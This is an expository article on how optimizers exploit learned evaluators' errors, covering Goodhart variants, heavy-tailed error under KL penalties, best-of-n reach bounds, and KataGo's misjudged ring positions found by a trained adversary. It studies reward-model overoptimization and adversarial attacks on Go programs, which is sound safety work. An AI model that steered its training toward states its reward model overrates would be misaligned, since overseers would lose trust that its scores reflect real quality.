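# Evaluator Errors and the States an Optimizer Actually Reaches

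## Background: learned evaluators, optimizers and error tails

A learned evaluator is a function, usually a neural network trained on examples, that scores candidates such as board positions, texts or plans. The score stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure, such as who will win a game or how helpful an answer is. An optimizer is any procedure that produces candidates and favours those with high scores. Game programs combine the two, as do the training methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and optimizers sometimes land on the candidates that the evaluator overrates, but often they do not, for reasons that have as much to do with the optimizer as with the evaluator.

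Wu (2019) introduced the Go program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from any position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a family of positions, built around a large ring of stones, that this network badly misjudges. In the games they studied, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the opponent captured the ring and won.

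KataGo and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero both became far stronger when they relied more heavily on fallible evaluators. Wang and colleagues also estimate that KataGo is about 1,762 Elo points stronger when it simulates 512 lines of play before each move, scoring positions with its network, than when it plays without looking ahead. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of roughly ten to one, so 1,762 points would mean odds of about 25,000 to one, if the scale holds over so wide a gap. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 Elo when it simply played its most probable move, and at 5,185 with search.

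### The terms, with an example

Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar city picks a restaurant by its average star rating. Each restaurant is a *state*, the thing to score. The rating is the *evaluator*, and U(s) is the score it gives to state s. The *true value*, V(s), is how good dinner there would be. The *error* is the difference between them, X(s) = U(s) − V(s), so a bad restaurant that has bought five hundred glowing reviews has a large positive error. The *optimizer* is the diner's procedure of comparing ratings and choosing the highest. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of restaurants the diner would get without any selection, by walking into the first open one.

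Suppose this fraud is one of 5,000 restaurants in the city and has the top rating. A diner who compares four randomly chosen places each evening will come across it about once in 1,250 evenings, while a diner who uses the same wrong ratings to sort the whole city will eat there on the first night.

The same terms fit the two systems that have supplied most of the evidence.

| Term | Go program | Language model |
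| --- | --- | --- |
| State | a board position | an answer to a prompt |
| Evaluator (U) | the value network | a reward model |
| True value (V) | the result under good play by both sides | how good the answer really is |
| Optimizer | tree search | best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
| Reference distribution | play straight from the policy network, without search | the answers of the untuned model |

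A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In a Go program, the policy network estimates which moves are worth considering.

### How optimizers produce and select states

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimizer of the three. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe it as searching "very locally around the initial policy", where a policy is the probability distribution from which a model draws its outputs. The procedure does not tune the language model, so it can select a strange text that the reward model would score highly only if the untuned model happens to write that text.

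In reinforcement learning, selection in one round affects what the model produces in the next. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. After many rounds, the model may routinely write texts that the original would almost never have written.

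To limit this drift, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the untuned policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), a measure in nats of how far distribution P has moved from distribution Q. Its main purpose, as Kwa and colleagues explain, is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where one hopes its errors are small.

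KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the untuned model, but gives little information about which outputs have become more likely. For example, suppose the untuned model writes a certain text once in a million attempts. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and the text will appear among its candidates in about one run in a thousand. A trained policy that writes the text half the time and otherwise behaves as before has a divergence of about 6.2 nats. The two divergences are nearly equal, but the trained policy is at least 500 times as likely to produce the text. Gao and colleagues likewise advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different methods.

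Tree search works on moves instead of whole texts. Before each move, KataGo runs a number of playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and walks down the tree of continuations examined so far. At every position it takes the move c with the highest value of

Q(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).

Q(c) is the average of the value network's scores, from the point of view of the player to move, over all the positions examined beneath that move. P(c) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N(c) is the number of earlier playouts through it, N is the total for all the moves available from the same position, and k is a constant that Wu sets at 1.1. The first term favors moves that have scored well, and the second favors moves that have a high probability under the policy network but few playouts so far. When a playout reaches a position outside the tree, the program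 adds that position, scores it with the value network, and includes the score in the averages for the moves that led to it. After the last playout, the program generally plays the move that received the most playouts. The number of positions the program examines before playing a move is called the number of *visits* for that move.

Both networks learn from games that the program plays against itself. The policy network trains to match the choices of the search, and the value network trains to predict the winner. Since both players are copies of KataGo, the result can differ from what good play would produce where the copies share a blind spot.

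A Go program encounters states both in its search and on the real board. The policy network largely controls which states appear in the search, since a move with a tiny P(c) gets few playouts or none, but on the real board the opponent makes half the moves. Gleave, McLean and colleagues note in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the ring positions rarely occur in human games, although a player who knows the trick can reliably create them. Wang and colleagues found that trick by training an *adversary*, a second optimizer whose only task was to beat a fixed KataGo.

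### Light and heavy tails

The harm rare errors can do depends on how large they get as they become rarer. Statisticians describe this by the tail of a distribution, the probability P(X > x) for large x. The tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues formally define X as heavy-tailed when e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

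The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail. With a standard deviation of 1, one draw in a thousand exceeds about 3.1, and one in a million exceeds about 4.8. Under a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x² for every x above 1, one draw in a thousand exceeds about 32, and one in a million exceeds 1,000. Going from a thousand draws to a million therefore raises the largest error one should expect by about half under the normal distribution and about thirtyfold under the power law.

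The difference matters because an optimizer has access only to the sum U = V + X. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, probably one of them is extreme and the other ordinary, so an enormous score may come almost entirely from error. With two normal quantities of similar spread, a very large sum usually means that both are fairly large, so a high score is still evidence of a high true value.

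Strictly speaking, none of the systems discussed here can have heavy-tailed errors. A language model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, and a distribution over a finite set is bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes on large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. This definition is harder to apply to KataGo, because a win probability lies between 0 and 1 and its error can never exceed 1. In Go, the "tail" is how often errors close to 1 occur. That frequency depends on which positions are sampled, while the network determines only the error at each position.

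### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now know it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

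Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, expanded an essay that Garrabrant had published in 2017 and separated four mechanisms behind the slogan. Two of them need only selection on an imperfect score. (In causal Goodhart, the other two being set apart by what people do, someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal; in adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims exploits it.)

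*Regressional Goodhart* is the loss from selecting ordinary noise. If the score is the true value V plus independent noise X, selecting for a high score selects for both high value and high noise. If V and X are both normal with mean 0 and equal spread, a state that scores 4 has, on average, a true value of 2 and an error of 2. Its true value is lower than its score, but on average still higher than that of a state that scored 3. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats this type of Goodhart as the easiest of the four to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can discount each score for the noise it probably contains.

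*Extremal Goodhart* is the loss that occurs when optimization reaches unusual states where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. It is related to out-of-sample prediction in statistics. A wind gauge, for example, may read correctly up to its design limit but too low in a hurricane. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, an example from Gao and colleagues, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. Any optimizer that selects at all therefore has regressional losses, but it has extremal losses only if it leaves the familiar region.

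How an optimizer searches also matters. Sören Mind's *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (2017) contrasts picking the top scorer from many data points, which exploits whatever noise those points contain, with altering a flexible input until a network makes an error. Researchers use the second method to make adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network.

Neither Goodhart category specifies how heavy the error's tail is, but recent theoretical results depend on it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which law holds. Even independent noise, the regressional case, can eliminate all the benefit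 of hard selection if its tail is heavy enough.

### Three questions about an error

The example of the two diners suggests that, in general, a catastrophic error matters in proportion to the chance that the optimizer produces and selects the state with that error. This chance is the optimizer's *reach* for the state, and it equals the probability of producing the state times the probability of selecting it once produced. The expected harm from one bad state is its reach multiplied by the loss it would cause.

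The claim can hardly be false as arithmetic, but it is useful only if people can estimate reach before the harm occurs, and reassuring only if reach stays small as optimizers become stronger. Testing it requires treating three questions separately.

- **Does the error exist?** This concerns the evaluator alone. For a large neural network the safe assumption is yes, given how many kinds of model have turned out to have adversarial examples.
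- **Can this optimizer produce the state?** The answer depends on the reference distribution, on the budget of samples or visits, on whether training shifts the distribution, and on anyone else who supplies states.
- **Would it then select the state?** An overestimate does no harm if the score still loses to the competition. A terrible answer worth −10 that a reward model overrates by 8 scores −2, and any ordinary answer at 0 beats it. Underestimates work the other way, since the optimizer passes over a good state and the cost is a missed opportunity.

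For KataGo's ring positions, the answer to the first question is yes in every game it plays. Such rings seldom form in ordinary games, so the search relies mostly on the value network's accuracy on common positions. The trained adversary causes a ring to form, which changes the answer to the second question even though the network's weights stay the same.

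## Error tails depend on which states are sampled

An evaluator's weights determine its error on every state, including states that are never sampled. These errors have a probability distribution, and therefore a tail, only when some process samples the states. "Heavy-tailed error" therefore describes an evaluator together with a sampler, and the same evaluator's errors can be light-tailed under one sampler and heavy-tailed under another.

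To see how much the sampler matters, number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose the evaluator overrates state k by k. Sampler A draws state k or higher with probability 2^−(k−1), so each state is half as likely as the one before it. Sampler B draws state k or higher with probability 1/k². In n draws, the median of the largest error is roughly the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.69/n.

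| Number of draws | Median largest error, sampler A | Median largest error, sampler B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 11 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | about 1,200 |

The two columns differ only in the sampler. Sampler A would need around 2^1,200 draws to have an even chance of producing an error as large as the largest one sampler B typically produces in a million draws.

A small test would usually lead to the wrong conclusion that B is safer than A. The average error is 2 under A and about 1.6 under B, and B is less likely than A to produce an error of at least 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. B is worse only for errors of 7 or more, which occur in about 2% of draws or fewer under either sampler.

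If the list ends at state one million, both distributions are bounded and neither is formally heavy-tailed. This would hardly affect an optimizer that makes a thousand draws from B, because the power law still describes nearly everything it is likely to draw. Whether a tail counts as heavy therefore also depends on how far into it the optimizer gets.

Careful statements of the theory specify which policy generates the samples. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, assumes an error that is "heavy-tailed under π₀", the untuned policy. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) define the tail of a reward model's score under a reference policy, separately for each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail for them means that many answers score close to the maximum. This tail describes the whole score,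 which combines true value with error.

### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can completely fail to contain a reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed under the untuned model.

Their basic theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of numbers with a finite mean. For any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original of less than ε.

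The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. Since those values are all larger than t, the change adds roughly c or more to the mean. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The penalty therefore shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain in the mean does not.

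Let c be 10 and t one million. Under sampler B, the chance of drawing the millionth state or a later one rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This raises the average error from 1.6 to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats from the original sampler. Giving the same states the same probability under sampler A raises the average error from 2 to 12, with a divergence of 6.9 nats. Any change that raises A's average to 12 requires at least 4.9 nats. This fits a companion theorem that, for a light-tailed distribution, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain vanishes as the limit approaches zero.

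Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models. A reward model scores only the finished text, and each new token extends the text deterministically, so one can reweight whole texts by their scores and derive the next-token probabilities that would generate them in the new proportions. If the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected score, almost no KL divergence from the untuned model, and a true value no better than that model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of optimization is lost; the theorem does not imply that the policy becomes worse than the untuned model.

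The argument does not require value and error to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find one. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, these policies almost always behave like the untuned model but very occasionally produce a text with an enormous score, so an observer who sees only a sample of their outputs may notice nothing. A reader objected that training would have to encounter some of those texts, and that such extreme scores would be easy to spot. The criticism was accepted, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult" in the post. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, in which case the true value may rise too.

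Small average divergence can also allow rare extreme choices in other settings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a procedure that draws n values, picks the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. The mutual information between the values and the choice, a KL-based measure of how strongly the choice depends on them, stays bounded as n grows. But if the values have the heavy tail P(X ≥ x) = exp(−√x), the expected value of the pick grows at least in proportion to log n. The paper shows that limiting Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, keeps the expected score finite for tails of this kind. This guarantee covers the score but not the true value.

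### Light-tailed error that is independent of value

The outlook is much better when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty strength β falls to zero.

The form of the optimal policy makes this plausible. The policy multiplies the untuned model's probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, that factor is proportional to e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, e^(X/β) has the same average at every level of true value, so it cancels out, and true value shifts upward exactly as it would if the evaluator made no errors. When the error is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and can't be cancelled.

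The split between heavy and light tails also appears without any KL penalty. Suppose an optimizer accepts a random state among those with a score of at least t, and t then rises. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a model of an agent that takes any acceptable action. They prove two results for independent V and X:

- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the accepted states returns to the average over all states.
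- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, in the sense that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, and V has no upper limit, the average true value goes to infinity.

Suppose an evaluator's error X satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x², and a state passes if its true value plus the error exceeds 1,000. A state with a true value of 0 needs an error above 1,000 to pass, and a state with a true value of 3 needs an error above 997. The better state is only 0.6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of a higher true value. If the error is instead standard normal and the threshold is 10, the two states need errors above 10 and 7, and the better state is more than a hundred billion times as likely to pass.

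The proof for heavy tails extends this comparison to all values of V by dividing them into four regions:

- Very negative values hardly matter, because they are rare and need even larger errors to pass.
- For moderate values, the tail of X is so flat that passing leaves their relative frequencies almost unchanged.
- Cases where V and X each supply a substantial part of the score are improbable, since one extreme error is a likelier explanation than two fairly large contributions.
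- Values of V near or above the threshold are too rare to compete, because V has the lighter tail.

Only the moderate region has any weight in the limit, and there the distribution of V looks as it did before selection.

Bayesian statisticians have long found the same property useful. When a source of information may conflict with the data, they can give it a heavy-tailed distribution, so that the source has little influence on the result if the conflict is large enough. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces this strategy to de Finetti in 1961. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also reach a result that depends on the tails, but they use a different method from Kwa and colleagues. They examine how the correlation between measure and goal changes as selection on the measure becomes stricter.

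According to a reply beneath *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, if value and error are both heavy-tailed, selecting on a score threshold yields unlimited amounts of whichever has the heavier tail and no gain in the other, unless the tails are very similar. This again assumes independence, an assumption described there as "pretty unrealistic".

### When the size of the error depends on the true value

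Light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error therefore has mean zero and a light tail at every value of V.

Strong selection does not lead to high true value. A state scored without error scores 6 only if its true value is 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. A state in the noisy middle band scores 6 with an error of 5 or 6, which happens about once in 800 draws. Among high scorers, states from the noisy band therefore outnumber states with high true value by more than a million to one.

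Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value. Direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, because states there need the least error to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, since the average true value still stops rising. If every state had the same noise, with a standard deviation of 2, the average true value at a score of t would be t/5, which rises without limit. It levels off when the evaluator is perfect on the best states but noisy on mediocre ones.

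Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between goal and error directly. Their abstract states that with light tails dependence does not change the nature of the effect, which might seem to contradict the counterexample. Their theorem, however, covers only goals and errors that are jointly normal, with a larger variance for the goal than for the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, the average goal among states that score above m is approximately

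m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows with m whenever a exceeds b. If the error has a larger variance than the goal, their covariance can be below −a. The formula then turns negative, and harder selection makes the outcome worse without limit. Jointly normal variables cannot reproduce the counterexample, where the error's spread changes abruptly with the true value.

For heavy tails, Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze one form of dependence, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. The goal is never negative in this example, and strong selection drives it to zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now denotes a shape parameter that is larger for lighter tails. A lighter error tail therefore makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. The tail still determines how extreme the errors become, but their effect on true value depends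 on which states have them.

That dependence is probably common. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and they suspect this is why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa's group sampled appear light-tailed.

### Scores with an upper limit

The theorems on KL penalties and thresholds let scores grow without limit, but a win probability cannot exceed 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, treat bounded and unbounded scores together, at least for best-of-n, by replacing each score with its rank u, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores lower. An answer at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the answers the model would write. Q(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u. This Q is unrelated to the Q(c) of tree search.

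Suppose the procedure draws N answers. An answer at rank u wins if the other N − 1 all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers could be the winner. The average true value of the selected answer is therefore

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) shifts toward the top of the reference distribution. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% almost half the time. Drawing more answers can lower the average true value, V(N), only if Q(u) falls somewhere as u rises.

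This formula depends only on the ranks of the scores. Passing every score through 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps all numbers to between 0 and 1, can shrink the largest error from thousands to less than 1, but it changes neither the winner nor V(N). The change does affect an optimizer with a KL penalty, because that optimizer uses the size of the scores, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense.

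To find out how Q behaves near the top, Gui and colleagues assume that true value is bounded and that an underlying, unbounded score equals true value plus independent noise. Q then depends on the proportion by which an error's likelihood falls when the error is slightly larger. For normal (Gaussian) noise, this proportion grows with the size of the error, so at extreme scores the only credible explanation is a high true value, and Q rises to the maximum. For Laplace noise, whose tail is exactly exponential, the proportion is constant. An extreme score is then some evidence of quality, but a still higher score adds no further evidence, and Q levels off between the average and the maximum. For heavy-tailed noise, the proportion shrinks to zero as errors grow, and Q returns to the average of the reference distribution. Neither of the two threshold theorems covers exponential tails, so the Laplace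 result also fills that gap.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer has true value 1 and a wrong one 0, and the noise has a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls roughly as 1/x³. The formulas then give these chances that the selected answer is correct:

| Answers drawn | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
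| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 73% | 52% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

In the heavy-tailed case, 11 is the best number of answers to draw. With 11 answers, the result is almost the same as with Laplace noise, although the two evaluators have very different limits.

Whether an error distribution is formally heavy-tailed can also be irrelevant at realistic budgets. Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed too, so selection must eventually lose its benefit. But in simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found no decline for that distribution, while distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom all showed one. They also prove that mixing any proportion of heavy-tailed error, however small, into Gaussian error eventually brings the true value back to the average, though a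 smaller proportion delays this. No experiment with a finite number of candidates can rule out that the true value falls back to the average at larger budgets.

### Gaussian noise that is largest on bad states

The favorable Gaussian result depends on noise being equal at every level of true value. Gui and colleagues prove that if Gaussian noise varies with true value and is greatest at one level, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows. If the noisiest states are bad, a large enough n gives worse results than a random draw.

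Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer but only two and a half for a wrong one. If both kinds are equally common, about 65 wrong answers score near 5 for every correct one. The difference in means matters less at higher scores because its effect on the log odds grows in proportion to the score, while the effect of the difference in spreads grows with the square of the score. The noisy band in the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues wins for the same reason.

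In simulations where noise was largest at low true value, the average true value of the selected candidate could begin to decline after only a few candidates. True value ranged from about −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. When score and true value had a correlation of 0.5, best-of-n did best with 4 candidates. By 512 candidates, the average true value had fallen by 1.94 from its peak, to below what random selection would give. With a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, but the average true value still declined after peaking at 32 candidates.

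For outcomes that are either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues need no assumption about the noise. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state with score s is good equal the odds in the reference distribution times the ratio of the density of s among good states to its density among bad ones. Selecting the highest-scoring states is reliable if this ratio grows without limit as s rises, useless if it approaches 1, and harmful if it falls below 1.

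For a value network, the ratio compares how often won and lost positions receive a win estimate of, say, 99%. An opponent who steers games toward lost positions with such estimates lowers the ratio. In language models, the source of the answers can have a similar effect. Gui and colleagues used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B to score answers to a set of Python programming problems and examined the highest-scoring eighth. Among answers written by Llama 3 8B, the top eighth was correct 13.0 percentage points more often than the average answer, but among Claude 3 Haiku's answers it was correct 12.7 points less often.

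## How likely a given optimizer is to select a rare error

Let A be a set of states that the evaluator badly overrates, and let q be the probability that one draw from the reference distribution lands in A. An optimizer's reach for A is the probability that its final choice is in A. We can put an upper limit on this reach if we know q and a little about the optimizer, even if we don't know which states A contains. In the running example below, q is one in a million.

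### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n can return a state in A only if at least one of its n draws lands there. One draw misses A with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The reach is therefore at most

1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

When q = 10^−6, best-of-64 selects from A at most 0.0064% of the time. This upper bound rises to 0.1% with 1,000 draws and reaches 50% at about 693,000 draws.

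The reach equals 1 − (1 − q)^n if every state in A outscores every state outside it, and is lower otherwise. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that, assuming no ties, best-of-n returns a given output with exact probability F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a reference draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If A is a single text, best-of-64 returns it about 0.0034% of the time when it ranks just above 99% of draws, and about once in 10^23 runs when it ranks in the middle.

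All these figures are for a single choice. If a service runs best-of-64 a million times a day and q is the same for every prompt, it will select from A an average of up to 64 times a day.

The limit nq holds because best-of-n never makes a state more than n times as probable as it is under the reference distribution. Any optimizer that multiplies each state's probability by at most k has a reach of at most kq. The same bound is the guarantee behind quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the reference distribution.

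### Policies with limited KL divergence

Suppose we know only that a trained policy's KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most D nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives a two-step proof of a family of inequalities, and the simplest of them limits how likely this policy is to select a rare error.

The proof begins by reducing each state to a yes-or-no answer: is it in A or not? Merging outcomes in this way can't increase KL divergence. If the policy puts probability p on A, then

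p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

The next step simplifies the left side. The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, the value it takes at p = 1/2, and (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − q)) is never negative. So p · ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For q = 10^−6, ln(1/q) is about 13.8, so the limit at 10 nats is 77%. Solving the unsimplified inequality numerically gives 76%. A policy can reach this limit exactly by raising the total probability of A to 76% without changing the relative probabilities among outcomes inside A or among those outside it.

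The KL limit is far weaker than the best-of-n limit, nq, because it depends on q only through its logarithm. If the error becomes a thousand times rarer, nq falls a thousandfold, but the KL limit at 10 nats falls only from 77% to 52%.

### Equal divergence, unequal reach

Comparing the two kinds of optimizer at equal KL requires the divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound rather than an exact value. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, the divergence of best-of-n from the reference never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output has a probability far below 1/n². This is usually true of long texts, so the formula is adequate for the comparison here.

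The table's last column gives the highest probability that any policy with the same divergence can assign to A, again for q = 10^−6.

| Draws (n) | Divergence in nats | Best-of-n selects A, at most | A policy aimed at A selects it, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0002% | 2.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% | 94% |

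The difference is largest at small divergences. A policy 0.19 nats from the reference can be about 10,000 times as likely to select A as best-of-2 is. Kwa and colleagues estimate that mixing one chosen output into a policy a small fraction α of the time adds about α · ln(α/q) nats of divergence. Producing a one-in-a-million text 1% of the time therefore adds only about 0.09 nats.

The last column describes the worst case, and ordinary training may not come close to it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to over-optimize. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes online reinforcement learning as using much more KL than best-of-n. A trained policy may use most of its 10 nats on changes of style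 or length unrelated to A, in which case its reach could even be below the 5.8% of best-of-60,000.

Developers usually report KL divergence averaged over prompts, so the limit applies only to the policy's average reach. A policy with an average divergence of 0.01 nats over 1,000 equally common prompts could match the reference policy on 999 of them and diverge from it by 10 nats on the last.

### Coverage and the expected error

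Reach treats A as yes-or-no, but errors vary in size. A bound on the expected error uses the *density ratio* w(s), which is the policy's probability of state s divided by the reference probability of s. The *coverage* C is the average of w² over the reference distribution. It equals 1 if the policy matches the reference distribution, and it is large if the policy makes some states much more likely than the reference does.

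The expected size of the error under the policy is the reference average of w · |X|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

expected |X| ≤ √(C · mean squared error under the reference distribution).

A bound on Rényi divergence proved by Zhang and colleagues implies that the coverage C of best-of-n is at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. For best-of-64, coverage is therefore at most about 32, and the expected error is at most 5.7 times the root-mean-square error on reference draws. At 10 nats, best-of-n has a coverage of about 30,000, compared with about 580,000 for the policy aimed at A.

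Coverage is sensitive to concentrated changes in probability that barely affect KL. A policy that puts 1.2% of its probability on A is only 0.1 nats from the reference, but its coverage is about 140. Best-of-64 is about thirty times as far from the reference in KL, but its coverage is less than a quarter as large.

Suppose the evaluator overrates each state in A by 100 and makes no other errors. The root-mean-square error under the reference distribution is then 0.1. For the policy aimed at A, the coverage limit and the actual expected error are both 76. For best-of-64, the limit is 0.57, but the actual expected error is at most 0.0064. The limit is tight only if the policy multiplies each state's reference probability by a factor proportional to the size of the error there, and best-of-n cannot do this.

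*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage factor is unavoidable for any procedure that samples answers from a model and scores them with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the model's own answers. For each such procedure, there is a problem where its answers fall at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) short of those of a comparison policy with coverage at most C.

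Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall of best-of-N by the sum of two terms. The first is roughly C/N, apart from a logarithmic factor, and shrinks with N because extra draws make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates. The second is √(N · ε²) and grows with N because extra draws also bring in answers that the reward model overrates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at around 10,000 draws, where the bound becomes uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the shortfall grows at about the rate of the second term.

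Such constructions are worst cases. Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer best-of-n chooses, so mean squared error can be a poor guide to how well it will do. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that an evaluator can rank every pair of answers correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. An evaluator can also have a small squared error yet order many pairs wrongly. The coverage limit can therefore be extremely loose for best-of-n.

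### What a finite test can rule out

Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of q. Suppose testers draw m states from the reference distribution, check the true value of each, and find none in A. They can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/m, because if q were 3/m, a sample with no states in A would occur only about 5% of the time. The probability that best-of-n selects a state in A is then at most about 3n/m, so showing that it is below 1% requires checking about 300 states for each draw the optimizer will make.

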